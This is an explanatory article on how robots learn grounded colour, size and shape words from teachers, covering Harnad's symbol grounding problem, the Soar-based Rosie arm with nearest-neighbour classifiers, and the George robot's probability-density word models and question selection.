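# Grounded word meaning in robots: how teaching links colour, size and shape words to perception

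## The symbol grounding problem and what a taught word consists of

A grounded word is one that a system ties to something it can perceive or do, and not only to other words. People can teach robots such words. For example, someone puts a few blocks in front of a camera and says which ones are red, and the robot works out from its own measurements how to tell them from the rest, so that it can later find a red block it has never seen. Researchers have built machines that learn this way for more than twenty years, partly because people would like to tell a robot to put the large red block in the pantry and have it reach for the right one. Another motive is an old question about minds, how a symbol inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself.

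### The Chinese–Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Harnad (1990) gave that question its usual form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, where he argued against the view that thinking is only symbol manipulation. In the strict sense, a symbol system is a set of tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, with explicit rules for combining them. The rules apply to the tokens purely by shape. An outsider can read a consistent meaning into the tokens, but the system's operation does not depend on it.

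Suppose you had to learn Chinese, and all you had was a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. You look up one unknown character, find a string of other unknown characters, look those up, and so on for ever. Someone learning Chinese as a second language might eventually crack it, much as cryptologists have cracked ancient scripts, because that person already has a first language and a lifetime of dealing with the things that words refer to. Now suppose the dictionary is your only source for a *first* language. Harnad thought this task impossible, and thought that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. A machine that has only symbols is in this second position. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, when only other symbols define them. (John Searle's Chinese room, in which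 Searle imagines answering Chinese questions by rule without understanding a word, is Harnad's other example.)

Defenders of the symbolic view replied that symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that this takes the hard part for granted, because picking out the objects a symbol refers to is most of what a mind has to do. A learner whose dictionary definitions were already connected to the world would hardly need the dictionary. Harnad accepted that a program that only has to work, such as an automated dictionary, can do without grounded symbols, but expected grounding to also improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

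### Icons, categories and names

Harnad's proposed solution builds up from the senses and starts by separating two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discrimination is judging whether two things are the same or different, and how different they are. Identification is giving a thing a name and treating everything with that name as equivalent.

Harnad proposed that discrimination relies on *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the many shapes a horse projects on the retina. Laying one copy over another shows how much they differ. These copies don't work for naming, because there are endlessly many of them and they blend into each other, with no marked boundary between horses and donkeys. Identification therefore needs *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of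 a category from things that might be mistaken for them. A few of the detectors for these features may be innate, but Harnad expected most to come from experience.

The third layer is the symbols. A name attached to a categorical representation is an elementary symbol, and elementary symbols can combine. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, then "zebra = horse & stripes" inherits their grounding, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description. If a system only produces the name "horse" when horses are present, the name is just a reliable response, and it becomes a full symbol when the system can also use it in statements.

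Harnad deliberately left open how the system finds the right features. He suggested a neural network that receives the copies and adjusts its weights until it names them correctly, which requires someone to teach it by giving feedback on the names.

An old objection to the middle layer comes from philosophers who follow Wittgenstein on the word "game". They hold that the members of many everyday categories share no common feature, which would leave the network nothing to find. Harnad replied that sensory categories must have such features because people sort things so successfully, and that nobody had yet looked for them properly. But successful sorting doesn't prove that the features exist, because a procedure can also sort reliably by comparing a new thing with remembered examples, as some taught robots do, without isolating a common feature.

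### One red cube

When a camera views a five-centimetre red cube on a table, the vision software separates the cube from the table and produces a cloud of coloured points, roughly Harnad's icon. No two views of the cube produce the same cloud, so a word cannot usefully attach to the cloud itself. The software has to reduce the cloud to a few measurements.

*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2012) describes a robot arm whose vision system represents an object's colour by averaging the red, green and blue readings over the object. For a red cube, the averages might be 200, 40 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 255. These numbers are the cube's coordinates in a three-dimensional colour space. A space whose coordinates are measurements like these is called a *feature space*. A *category* is a region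 of a feature space whose members the system treats as the same kind, so reds occupy one region of the colour space and blues another.

The teacher indicates the cube and says "this is red". The cube's measurements and the word together make one *training example*. The teacher then adds a second example, an orange block at (200, 110, 40). A *classifier* is a procedure learned from such examples that decides whether an object belongs to a category, or scores how well it fits. Mohan and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the examples and labels a new object by a vote among the closest ones, with nearer examples counting for more. In the usual weighting, an example at distance *d* gets a vote of exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. A third block at (190, 60, 45) lies about 23 units from the red cube and 51 from the orange block. With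 σ at 30, the votes are 0.75 for red and 0.23 for orange, so the robot calls the block red.

The boundary of "red" in this example lies wherever the votes tie, so any further example can move it. It also depends on which other words the teacher has taught. A blue block at (30, 50, 190) is far from both examples but slightly closer to the red one (227 units against 235), so a robot that has only these two words, and no cut-off distance, will call it red. This is to be expected from Harnad's definition, which requires the features to separate members only from the alternatives the learner has met.

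The *word-category link* is the stored association between a word and a region of a feature space. In the robot that Mohan and colleagues built, memory ties "red" to an internal symbol, such as R43, and the vision system ties R43 to a region of the colour space. The intermediate symbol lets two synonyms share one region, or lets "orange" name both a colour and a shape. The link must also specify which feature space the word belongs to, and the cube alone cannot determine that, because it is red, small and cubic. Mohan and colleagues had their robot ask the teacher whether a new word describes colour, size or shape. They point out that a teacher could tie "red" to a shape, and the robot would use it that way from then on. The system in *Grounding Symbols in Multi-Modal Instructions* (2017) instead fits a statistical model for each word to a subset of the available measurements.

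The choice of coordinates affects how much teaching a colour word needs. If the cube is in shadow and each reading halves, to (100, 20, 20), its colour shifts by 104 units in red-green-blue coordinates, more than the 70 that separate the lit cube from the orange block. In the hue, saturation and brightness coordinates that *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations* (2017) gives for colour, only the brightness changes. A robot using these coordinates would need fewer examples to learn that the cube is still red in shadow.

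Size is simpler still. The robot measures how far the cube extends, and *Referential Uncertainty and Word Learning in High-dimensional, Continuous Meaning Spaces* (2016) lists width, height and length among the features of each object. "Large" is then a region at the upper end of the scale. However, where that region starts depends on the kind of object, since a large die is smaller than a small suitcase. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless used one scale for every object, which is reasonable when all the objects are foam blocks.

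### Why shape is harder

Colour takes three numbers whatever the object, but no comparable short list exists for shape. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (Vassallo, 2025), a paper in the philosophy of physics, treats shape as what remains of a figure when position, rotation and scale are ignored. A triangle in a plane has six coordinates. Removing two for position, one for rotation and one for scale leaves two, which is why two angles fix its shape. The same subtraction leaves 2*n* − 4 numbers for a figure with *n* corners, so a quadrilateral takes four and an outline traced with fifty points takes 96. Because the count grows with the complexity of the shape, a designer who wants one feature space for all shapes has to discard most of the outline while trying to keep the useful part.

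Designers represent shape with descriptors, single numbers that summarise an outline. In *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity*, Morgenstern, Hartmann and colleagues (2021) combined 109 descriptors to model how alike two silhouettes look to people, and still needed 22 dimensions after merging those that overlapped. One descriptor is solidity, the fraction of the area inside a rubber band stretched around the shape that the shape fills. Turning an object doesn't change its solidity, which is useful for objects on a table. But a cube's square outline, a disc and a triangle all have a solidity of exactly 1, so a robot cannot distinguish them by solidity alone.

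Compactness is a better measure of shape. One common definition is 4π times the area divided by the square of the perimeter, which gives 1 for a disc, 0.79 for a square and 0.60 for an equilateral triangle. But if a slightly ragged edge in the camera image makes the square's measured perimeter 10 percent too long, its compactness falls to 0.65, which is closer to the triangle's value than to a clean square's.

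Morgenstern and colleagues describe the underlying conflict between robustness and sensitivity. A robot that relies only on descriptors that stay constant when an object turns cannot learn to call the same tile "square" in one position and "diamond" in another. If a descriptor does change with orientation, it will make a rotated cube look like a new shape. Using many descriptors at once is sensible, but each one adds a dimension, and a handful of examples covers a space of twenty dimensions much more thinly than a space of three.

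All of this concerns flat outlines, but the cube is solid, and its outline changes with the viewpoint. It is a square from directly above and a hexagon from straight over one corner. Mohan and colleagues avoided the problem by using only objects with a distinctive outline from above. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) traces proposals for another approach, which describes an object as an arrangement of cylinders. Fixing the number of cylinders fixes the number of dimensions, but it also limits how complicated an object the robot can describe.

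### What a teacher can supply

Labelling a cube "red" gives the robot one positive example of the word. Under Mohan and colleagues' assumption that every object has a single colour, the label is also evidence that the cube is not blue.

A correction, given after the robot has used a word wrongly, tends to be more useful than an ordinary example. Suppose the robot calls a block at (200, 70, 40) red, and the teacher says "no, that's orange". The block was on the red side of the boundary, so storing it as an orange example moves the boundary further into red. A block at (190, 60, 45), which the robot had also called red, is only 15 units from the new example, and the vote among its nearest examples now goes to orange. A bare "no" helps less because it rules out one word without supplying another. Teachers also give negative examples without waiting for a mistake. In *Unpacking Human Teachers'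 Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning* (Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan, 2021), people taught a simulated table-top robot played by a researcher. One teacher built a blue wall, named it, then scattered the blocks and announced "This is not a blue wall."

The teacher's answer to a learner's question has the same content as a label or a yes or no, but the learner chooses the object and can pick one near a boundary, where its votes are almost tied. When either side can start an exchange, the interaction is called *mixed initiative*.

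People give free descriptions, such as "the little red block next to the cup", when they are not trying to teach. The robot first has to work out which object the phrase refers to, a step called reference resolution. It then has to match several words to several feature spaces without being told which word belongs to which. A missing word is also harder to interpret than in the other cases. Someone who says "the red block" has not denied that the block is small, so leaving out "small" is poor evidence that the word does not apply.

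A teacher's silence can also be deliberate. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked people how they would help robots learn to clean a room or push a box, and counted withholding as a teaching signal, along with evaluative feedback, corrective advice, demonstration and information sharing. Their robots were learning movements, and the idea is harder to apply to words, because a teacher who says nothing when a robot says "red" may agree or may not have been listening.

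### Categories written in by hand

A programmer could instead define the category by hand, for example by labelling a colour "red" if its hue is within 15 degrees of pure red and its saturation is above one half. Research on perceptual anchoring, which keeps a robot's symbols matched to the objects they stand for, has a standard component for such a rule. *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* calls it the predicate grounding relation, a correspondence between predicates such as "red" and values of measurable attributes. *Learning from Implicit Information in Natural Language Instructions* (2019) gives the example of a peak in a colour histogram that maps to the symbol "red". The relation can be either a programmer's thresholds or a learned classifier.

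Hand-written thresholds work immediately, anyone can inspect them, and a careless teacher cannot spoil them. However, the programmer has to foresee the lighting, the objects and the way the eventual user talks. Harnad made a similar argument about knowledge-based programs, which perform well until they meet an unforeseen case, and held that each patch only leads to another failure. He was criticising programs made only of symbols, whereas a threshold is applied to a camera reading. A hand-written "red" therefore meets the definition of a grounded word, but it is grounded in the programmer's idea of red, and a user whose idea of red differs has no way to tell the robot.

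Taught robots of this kind also rely heavily on hand-designed parts. Mohan and colleagues gave their robot no colour, size or shape categories at the start, but they decided in advance that it would measure these properties, and how. Harnad wanted the learner to discover which features matter, whereas here the designers chose the features and the teacher only divides up the resulting spaces. That is a large part of why a few examples can be enough, but it also strictly limits which words the robot can learn. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can teach their robot a word for a property that none of its feature spaces captures. If a teacher held up a series of shiny blocks and said "shiny" each time, the average colour of each block would carry almost no information about shininess.

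## A robot arm taught colour, size and shape words in conversation

The robot that Mohan and colleagues built starts with no words for colour, size or shape, and a teacher adds them by typing. It cannot learn a word such as "shiny", because its only feature spaces are for colour, size and shape. The robot is an arm over a table at the University of Michigan. A Kinect, a camera that records depth as well as colour, looks down on some foam blocks and on four places named the stove, the dishwasher, the garbage and the pantry. The teacher types into a chat window and points at a block by clicking on it in the live picture. A program that the researchers call the agent holds the conversation and controls the arm. It runs in Soar, a framework that supplies several kinds of memory and a way of choosing what to do next.

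When teaching starts, the agent can parse simple English and point to, pick up or put down an object, but its three classifiers are empty.

### How "orange" enters the vocabulary

Suppose the teacher types "Store the orange triangle". The parser picks out a verb and the phrase "the orange triangle", and the agent searches its long-term memory for an internal symbol linked to each descriptive word. The search finds nothing for "orange". Soar treats this failure as an impasse, which leads the agent to set the command aside and start a new exchange solely to learn the word.

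The agent first asks the teacher which property "orange" describes, and the teacher answers that it is a colour. A one-word reply would be hard to interpret by itself, so the agent keeps a stack of unfinished exchanges and interprets each reply in the context of the top one. It then creates a new symbol, say C31, assigns it to the colour classifier, and stores the link between "orange" and C31. The word has no content yet, because C31 is a class without members.

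The agent learns what "orange" looks like when the teacher clicks on a block and types "This is orange". It looks up the word, finds C31, and passes the block to the colour classifier as an example of C31. The vision system has also measured the block's size and outline, but the example doesn't include them because the teacher's earlier answer selected the colour classifier. The agent then removes the exchange from the stack and returns to the command, where it still has to find out what "store" means.

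*Towards an Indexical Model of Situated Language Comprehension for Real-World Cognitive Agents* (Mohan, Mininger and Laird, 2013) describes how the agent, by then named Rosie, uses these links once it has learned them. To interpret "the red cylinder", it retrieves the symbol for each word (C22 for "red", for example) and looks for an object on the table that the classifiers have labelled with both symbols. If several objects fit, it uses the context or asks the teacher which one is meant. If none fits, it asks for examples to learn from. This last rule is a little crude, since there could equally be no red cylinder on the table.

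The teacher can volunteer "This is orange" at any time, or check what the agent has learned by asking "What color is this?" The agent asks questions only when it gets stuck, whereas other taught robots choose questions by how much they expect to learn from the answer.

### A block between red and orange

The colour classifier now has to decide how far "orange" extends. It takes the *K* stored examples closest to the new block, and each class *c* scores the sum of its own examples' distance-weighted votes:

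*S*(*c*) = Σ exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance from the new block to example *i*, and the robot picks the class with the highest score. Mohan and colleagues do not report *K* or σ, so the numbers below are illustrative and use *K* = 3.

The teacher has shown the robot two red blocks and one orange block, and now puts down a block that measures (200, 78, 42).

| Stored example | Red, green, blue | Distance | Vote with σ = 30 | Vote with σ = 10 |
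| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange | 200, 110, 40 | 32.1 | 0.565 | 0.0059 |
| Red | 180, 50, 45 | 34.5 | 0.515 | 0.0026 |
| Red | 200, 40, 40 | 38.1 | 0.447 | 0.0007 |

The closest example is orange, but with σ at 30 the two red examples together score about 0.96 against 0.56 for orange, so the robot calls the block red. With σ at 10, votes fade so quickly with distance that the orange example outweighs the two red ones, and the robot calls the same block orange. Near the boundary between two words, the robot's answer therefore depends on σ, which the teacher never sees, and on how many examples of each word the teacher has given.

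If the teacher now says "This is orange", the block becomes an orange example, and the robot will get it right next time. But one correction doesn't move the boundary very far. With σ still at 30, a slightly redder block at (200, 65, 42) is still labelled red. The new orange example is only 13 units away and has a vote of 0.91, but the two red examples, each about 25 units away, have votes of 0.70 each, or about 1.4 together.

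Mohan and colleagues chose this type of classifier for practical reasons, and say that their approach doesn't depend on it. The classifier can learn from a new example without retraining, it can handle many classes, and a class can occupy several separate regions of the feature space. A category therefore doesn't have to be sensible. If a teacher called both red and blue blocks "red", the robot would learn a "red" that covers two separate regions.

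### The symbol between the word and the category

Labelling each stored example "orange" directly would be simpler than using the symbol C31. Mohan and colleagues say the symbol could later allow for synonyms and words with two meanings. The 2012 procedure can't yet handle synonyms, because it creates a new symbol for each new word. If a teacher taught "red" and then "scarlet", the robot would have two classes for the same part of the colour space, and each scarlet example would shrink the area it classified as red.

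Soar can search its store of facts from either end, so the teacher has to link "red" to its symbol only once for the agent to use the link in both directions. The agent follows a command by using the word to find the symbol and then the block. It can also answer the question "What color is this?" by finding the word for the symbol that the classifier returns when given a block.

### What the evaluation measured

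Soar Technology, a firm in Ann Arbor, ran the tests. For each of the three properties, the testers drew 12 objects at random from a set with four colours, two sizes and four shapes. They showed the robot one object at a time and asked a question such as "What color is this?" An object became a training example only if the agent gave no answer or a wrong one, in which case the testers supplied the right word. They repeated the process until the agent had two perfect rounds in a row, and averaged the results over three runs.

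The agent named every colour correctly after an average of one example per colour, and every size after 1.5 examples per size. For shapes, it reached 96 percent accuracy after 12.9 examples per shape.

The testers taught and tested the robot on the same 12 objects, but the colour result is still evidence that it can generalise. It stored one example per colour, four blocks in all, and correctly named the other eight. The four colours were distinct, which made the test easier. No test object resembled the block between red and orange described above, so the test gives little evidence of whether the robot draws its colour boundaries where the teacher would. For size, the robot had only two words to choose from, so a guess would be right half the time.

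The shape result is odder, because the agent received about 52 examples (12.9 for each of four shapes) from only 12 objects. The testers must therefore have corrected it more than four times per object on average. Either the measurements of a block changed from one showing to the next, or different shapes lay so close together in the feature space that neighbouring examples outvoted the right one. Mohan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the features that the agent uses for shape, which fits both explanations. The 96 percent also falls short of the perfect rounds that the stopping rule required.

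Mohan and colleagues present the uneven numbers of examples as a strength of interactive teaching. The agent collects examples only where it fails, so it gathers many for shape and few for colour without the teacher having to plan this. That seems right, and it saves the teacher effort, although the result depended partly on the testers' habit of correcting every mistake.

A further test used nine nouns and adjectives, three prepositions and three actions, none of which the agent had learned. The testers gave it commands built from random combinations of these words. On the first command, the agent started 24 exchanges with the teacher. The number fell with later commands until the teacher only had to type the command itself. With only 15 words to learn, the agent had to run out of questions eventually, but the test showed that words learned during one command carried over to the next. When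 the agent did not have to move the arm, it replied in under 1.1 seconds.

### Could "red" name a shape?

Mohan and colleagues point out that a teacher could tie "red" to a shape, because the agent asks the teacher which property a new word describes. If the teacher answers "shape", the agent creates a symbol in the shape classifier and links "red" to it. When the teacher then clicks on a blue triangle and types "This is red", the agent sends the triangle's outline measurements to the shape classifier and ignores its colour. From then on, "pick up the red block" sends the arm to a triangle of any colour.

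The experiments Mohan and colleagues report do not directly test this claim, although they say they evaluated it by teaching and testing the agent on a variety of words. The testers kept a separate set of objects for each property and asked for colour words when they wanted colours and shape words when they wanted shapes. Mohan and colleagues report no trial in which a teacher attached a familiar word to the wrong property. The evaluation supports a weaker claim, that the categories come from the teaching, because all three classifiers started empty.

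The stronger claim is still very probably true, because the program treats "red" like any other unknown adjective until the teacher answers the question. An experiment to test this would be easy to run. The number of examples needed to learn a word depends on which classifier receives them, so the existing results suggest that "red" would take about 13 examples to learn as the name of a shape, compared with one as a colour.

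The teacher's answer to the question determines which property the word names, and their examples determine which region of that feature space it covers. A wrong answer matters much more than a wrong example, because every later example is then applied to the wrong property.

Because the agent asks what kind of word it is learning, it doesn't have to work this out from further use, as a child must. Asking is sensible for a robot and accounts for much of the learning speed, but it relies on a teacher who can answer "colour" and an agent that already understands that word.

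The teacher also has to choose exactly one property for each word, so the method doesn't handle a word like "tomato", which needs a colour and a shape together. Mohan and colleagues wanted a future version to learn sentences such as "cans are gray cylinders".

### Where the teaching breaks down

The method relies on every block having one colour, because the robot averages the colour over the whole object. If half of a block is red at (200, 40, 40) and half is yellow at (220, 200, 40), the average is (210, 120, 40), which is only 14 units from the orange example in the table. The robot would call the block orange, although no part of it is orange. Correcting the robot would make things worse, because it would store a point in the middle of the orange region under another name.

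That failure is at least predictable, and so are the mistakes that come from using one size scale for every object. The agent also has no defence against a teacher's slip. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge this and assume a teacher who knows the state of the table and is unlikely to make mistakes. If the teacher clicks on the wrong block, the agent may store a blue block as an example of red. The classifier can't detect the error because it allows a category to have separate patches, so the false example stays among the blues. If the teacher has already given several similar blue examples, they may outvote it. Early on, when there is only one example of each colour, they can't, so the ability to learn "red" from one block also lets one mistake ruin it.

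A wrong answer to the property question does more damage. If the teacher mistakenly says that "red" is a shape and then shows the robot a red cube, a red ball and a red triangle, the shape classifier receives three different shapes under one symbol. Those examples then compete with the correct ones for "triangle", and the robot starts to call some triangles red when asked about their shape. Mohan and colleagues were studying ways for a teacher to correct earlier instructions, but had not yet built any into the agent.

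In *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, a chapter in a 2019 book, Laird, Mohan and colleagues wrote that Rosie still treated every instruction as correct. They argued that a person's time is valuable, so a robot of this kind has to learn from a few good examples, and that a teacher who wants to help will mostly supply good ones. They conceded that this may not hold for novice teachers. Novices are the people one would most like such a robot to serve.

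### Prepositions and verbs built on the first words

Once the robot has learned some colour and shape words, the teacher can use them to teach other words. To teach "left of", the teacher types a sentence such as "The red object is left of the blue object", and the robot needs the words "red" and "blue" to identify the two blocks.

The agent learns relations such as "left of" differently from colours. It starts with a few built-in relations. Along each of the three axes of the table, one object can be less than, greater than or aligned with another, and there is some distance between their nearest surfaces. From the first example of "left of", the agent records all the relations that hold: less than on the *x* axis (left to right), aligned on the *y* axis (front to back) and aligned in height. This is too strict, because it requires the two blocks to sit exactly side by side. In the second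 example the block is further along the *y* axis in one direction, and in the third it is further in the other. The agent adds each as a permitted alternative. After three examples it allows any position on the *y* axis, which is roughly the ordinary meaning of "left of".

The agent also records the distances. Distance stops mattering if it varies widely across the examples, as it does for "left of", but the range stays narrow for "near". When asked to put a block to the left of the pantry, the agent uses the average distance from its examples to choose a spot. It learns only the teacher's point of view, so its "left" would be reversed for someone on the opposite side of the table.

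The agent judged 94 percent of 144 test arrangements correctly after about three examples per preposition. It needed one example for "behind" and between four and five for "near".

The agent learns verbs by drawing on everything it has learned so far. When told "Store the orange triangle", it asks for the goal, and the teacher explains that the triangle should be in the pantry. If the agent can't work out how to reach that goal, the teacher gives the steps one by one, using actions it already has, such as picking up and putting down. The agent carries them out, then replays the episode from memory, uses its model of each action to work out which conditions mattered, and keeps the result as rules. After an average of 1.26 examples per command, it carried out every new command in the test correctly. For "move" with "to the right of", two examples were enough for all 64 combinations of objects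 and places. Because the agent defines a verb by the state it leads to, it could not learn the difference between "push" and "move".

### What later versions changed

After 2012 the research moved away from colour words. Mohan's doctoral dissertation, *From Verbs to Tasks* (2015), studied how the robot could learn whole tasks from dialogue, and later versions of the robot increasingly had their perceptual words installed in advance. Lindes, Mininger and colleagues (2017), in *Grounding Language for Interactive Task Learning*, gave Rosie a new language system with a hand-written grammar. That system links "green" to a symbol in a fixed store of knowledge shared by the language and vision parts, and the teacher plays no part in making the link.

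Kirk and Laird (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, list nine colours, four shapes and four sizes among the primitives that their agent has from the start, and note that earlier versions had learned classifiers for them. While learning 40 games and puzzles, the agent acquired new words of a different kind, such as "captured". When a teacher explains that the goal of tic-tac-toe is to have three captured locations in a line, the agent asks for a definition of "captured", and the teacher replies that a location below a red block is captured. The agent needs no classifier for "captured" because the word is connected to the world through "red" and "below", like "zebra" in Harnad's example.

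Kirk and Laird also dealt with words that have more than one meaning, which the 2012 design had left for later. "Clear", for example, may mean uncovered in one game, unmarked in another and transparent elsewhere. Their agent builds every possible interpretation of a sentence and checks each against the scene, which the teacher has set up as an example. If only one fits, the agent adopts it. If several fit, it looks for differences between them and can ask the teacher. The number of interpretations grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous words, but a sentence rarely contains more than three such words.

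By 2022 Rosie was learning long routines. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning*, Mininger and Laird (2022) taught it to patrol a simulated barracks, a task with branches, loops and subtasks. The Soar project's *Publications* list includes work from 2022 and 2024 on getting knowledge for new tasks from language models.

Mohan returned to simple words with a different design in *Characterizing an Analogical Concept Memory for Newellian Cognitive Architectures* (Mohan, Klenk and colleagues, 2020), which describes a simulated table-top agent called AILEEN. Its vision system is built before teaching starts. The designers trained a neural network on 12,000 simulated images to recognise a box, a cone, a ball and a cylinder, and gave the system a preset list of five colours. For each object, the vision system outputs one shape symbol and one colour symbol,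 with an error rate below 0.1 percent. The teacher only has to connect words to these symbols and, unlike the 2012 agent's teacher, can't use examples to shift the border between red and its neighbours.

AILEEN collects the scenes that go with a word and keeps what they have in common, so a red cone, a red box and a red ball should leave only the red symbol. It stores a new example only when it can't understand a lesson with what it has already learned. Because it doesn't ask the teacher which property a word describes, the choice of examples matters more. If every red object in the lessons happened to be a cone, the scenes would share the cone symbol too, and the agent could not tell from them which one the teacher meant.

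## Robots that choose which questions to ask their teacher

The robot arm at Michigan asks what a word means only when it gets stuck on one. George, a robot developed by researchers in Ljubljana, Saarbrücken, Birmingham, Freiburg and Vienna, also asks questions when nobody has given it a task. If it is unsure of the colour of an object on the table, it asks. If it has nothing more to learn from the objects there, it asks the teacher to show it something red, for example. George needs to estimate how well it knows each word to choose these questions, so its designers stored words in a form that makes such estimates possible.

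Skočaj, Vrečko and colleagues (2015) describe the finished robot, George, in *An integrated system for interactive continuous learning of categorical knowledge*. The teacher talks to George about household objects such as mugs, tea boxes and cans, and George learns words for their colours, two basic shapes ("elongated" and "compact") and the kinds of object. It finds objects with a depth camera, turns a sharper camera towards them one at a time, and uses its arm only for pointing.

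### A word as a curve

George represents a colour or shape word as a probability density. For a single feature, such as hue (a colour's position on the spectrum), the density is a curve. The curve for "red" is high at the hues of the red objects George has seen so far and close to zero elsewhere, and the area under it is always 1. With several features, the curve becomes a surface.

In *Incremental learning with Gaussian mixture models*, Kristan, Skočaj and Leonardis (2008) worked out how to update such a curve from one example at a time. The program places a small bell curve *K* at the value it has just measured, *x*ₙ, and shrinks the old curve to make room:

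*p*ₙ(*x*) = (1 − 1/*n*) · *p*ₙ₋₁(*x*) + (1/*n*) · *K*(*x* − *x*ₙ)

The fifth red object contributes a fifth of the new curve, and the hundredth contributes one percent. The program also sets the width of each bell, which shrinks with the fifth root of the number of examples. If the overall shape of the curve stays the same, halving the width takes 32 times as many examples. Early on, a few wide bells let the robot generalise from very little, and later, narrower bells let the curve follow finer detail.

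Unlike the Michigan agent, George does not keep its examples. When a curve contains too many bells (more than 15 in one experiment), the program replaces them with a smaller set that adds up to nearly the same curve. Kristan and colleagues compressed all their final curves this way, and recognition accuracy stayed at 98.6 percent.

George also has to find out which measurements a word depends on. It measures colour, shape, texture and brightness for every object, and it isn't told that "red" has nothing to do with texture. It does have groups of words that exclude each other, such as the colours, and for each group it looks for the features on which the curves overlap least. In *A basic cognitive system for interactive continuous learning of visual concepts*, a 2010 description of George by Skočaj, Janíček and colleagues, "blue" ended up as a density over three features and "compact" as a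 density over one. George's designers decided somewhat less in advance than the Michigan designers, who had fixed the features for each property by hand.

### What a "no" does to the curve

Suppose George asks "Is this red?" and the teacher answers "No, this is yellow". George adds the object to "yellow" in the usual way, and it also *unlearns* part of "red". Kristan and colleagues do this by multiplying the red curve by a factor that depends on the curve for the rejected example, *p*neg:

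*f*(*x*) = 1 − *p*neg(*x*) / max *p*neg

The factor is 0 at the peak of the rejected example and 1 far away from it. If the rejected example is a single bell curve, the red curve loses about 61 percent of its height one standard deviation from that peak and about 14 percent at two. The program then rescales the result so that the area under it is 1 again.

In one example, a teacher shows the program a fork with a red handle and a yellow head and calls it a red fork. The program samples the hue of all the fork's pixels, so its curve for "red" has two humps, one at red and one at yellow, and it rates the yellow head as even redder than the handle. The teacher then shows it a yellow ball and says the ball is yellow, not red. The hump at yellow nearly disappears, and only the handle still counts as red.

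A "no" has much more effect than a "yes" here. The hundredth positive example changes the curve by one percent, but a negative example reduces the curve to zero at that example's own peak, however many red objects the teacher has already shown. This makes corrections fast, but a mistaken "no" about an ordinary red object would put a hole in the middle of "red" that later examples would have to fill in.

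Kristan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels when teaching a program four colour words and two shape words with everyday objects. After 120 correct examples, the program recognised 98.6 percent of the properties in 300 test images. They then repeated the training but mislabelled every twentieth example in the second half, three in all, and accuracy fell to 92.3 percent. Unlearning those three examples brought it back to 98.6 percent. The experimenters knew which labels were wrong, whereas a teacher would have to notice that something had gone wrong and remember which object caused it.

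### Noticing a colour that has no name yet

To recognise a colour, George compares how well each curve fits the measurement and turns the comparison into probabilities. If it could choose only between red and blue, it would have to label every colour as one of the two, just as a robot that knows only "red" and "orange" calls a blue block red. George therefore includes an "unknown" model in the comparison, which represents all the colours nobody has taught it.

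Wyatt and colleagues (2010) give the formulas in *Self-Understanding and Self-Extension*. The unknown model fits every measurement equally well, so it wins only where all the learned curves are low. Its starting probability falls as the number of examples *N* grows:

*p*(unknown) = exp(−½ (*N*/σ)²)

The designer sets σ. The learned words share the remaining probability in proportion to how often the teacher has used them.

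In this made-up example, hue runs from 0 to 1. The curve for "red" is a bell curve centred at 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the curve for "blue" is centred at 0.60. The teacher has used both words equally often, and σ is 20. The curves stay fixed so that only *N* changes.

| Examples so far | Reddish-orange object, hue 0.08 | Yellow object, hue 0.13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | unknown 63%, red 37% | unknown over 99% |
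| 40 | red 85%, unknown 15% | unknown 95% |
| 100 | red over 99% | red over 99% |

If the unknown model scores highest, George asks an open question, "What colour is this?" If a learned word scores highest but without much confidence, George asks a yes/no question, "Is this red?" George would therefore ask an open question about the reddish-orange object after 20 examples and probably a yes/no question after 40.

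In the last row, after 100 examples of red and blue, the robot is practically certain that a yellow object is red, so it has no reason to ask. A larger σ postpones this, but for any fixed σ the probability of meeting something new still approaches zero as examples accumulate. The formula assumes that a robot that has seen a lot will rarely meet anything new, which is sensible on average but fails if the teacher sticks to two colours for a long time before introducing a third.

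### Choosing the question

Expected information gain is George's estimate of how much it would learn if the teacher told it a particular property of an object. It learns little from an answer it could have predicted. If George is sure that a mug is red but cannot decide whether it is elongated, the gain is higher for shape, so it asks about shape. George asks a yes/no question if it is fairly confident in its best guess and an open question if its confidence is low.

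When confidence is higher still, George labels the object itself instead of asking, and updates the curve with that label. If it is almost certain, it leaves the curve unchanged because the curve already fits. Skočaj and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may learn its own mistakes this way, so they made George conservative about learning from its own labels.

George also estimates the gain from teaching it did not ask for. When the teacher volunteers "This is a red object", George plans a learning step only if the estimated gain is large enough.

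George uses a different calculation for requests such as "Please show me something red". It looks at the curves without reference to any object and picks the word whose curve is weakest or most easily confused with others. George first answers the teacher, then learns what it can from the objects in view, then looks around for more, and makes a request only after that. The request has to use a word that George has already learned, so it can improve an existing category but cannot reveal a colour the teacher has not mentioned.

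A robot can ask different questions from the same probabilities, depending on how it measures doubt. *Knowledge gap detection for interactive learning of categorical knowledge* (Majnik, Kristan and Skočaj, 2013) sets out several measures, including the probability of the best guess and the ratio of that probability to the runner-up's. Suppose one object is red with probability 0.48 and orange with 0.46, while another is red with 0.40 and each of six other colours with 0.10. Judged by the best guess alone, the second object is more doubtful, at 0.40 against 0.48. Judged by the ratio, the first is far more doubtful, because its two leading colours are nearly tied. A robot using the ratio will therefore ask about objects on the borders between words it knows, while one using the plain probability will ask more about objects that no known word fits well.

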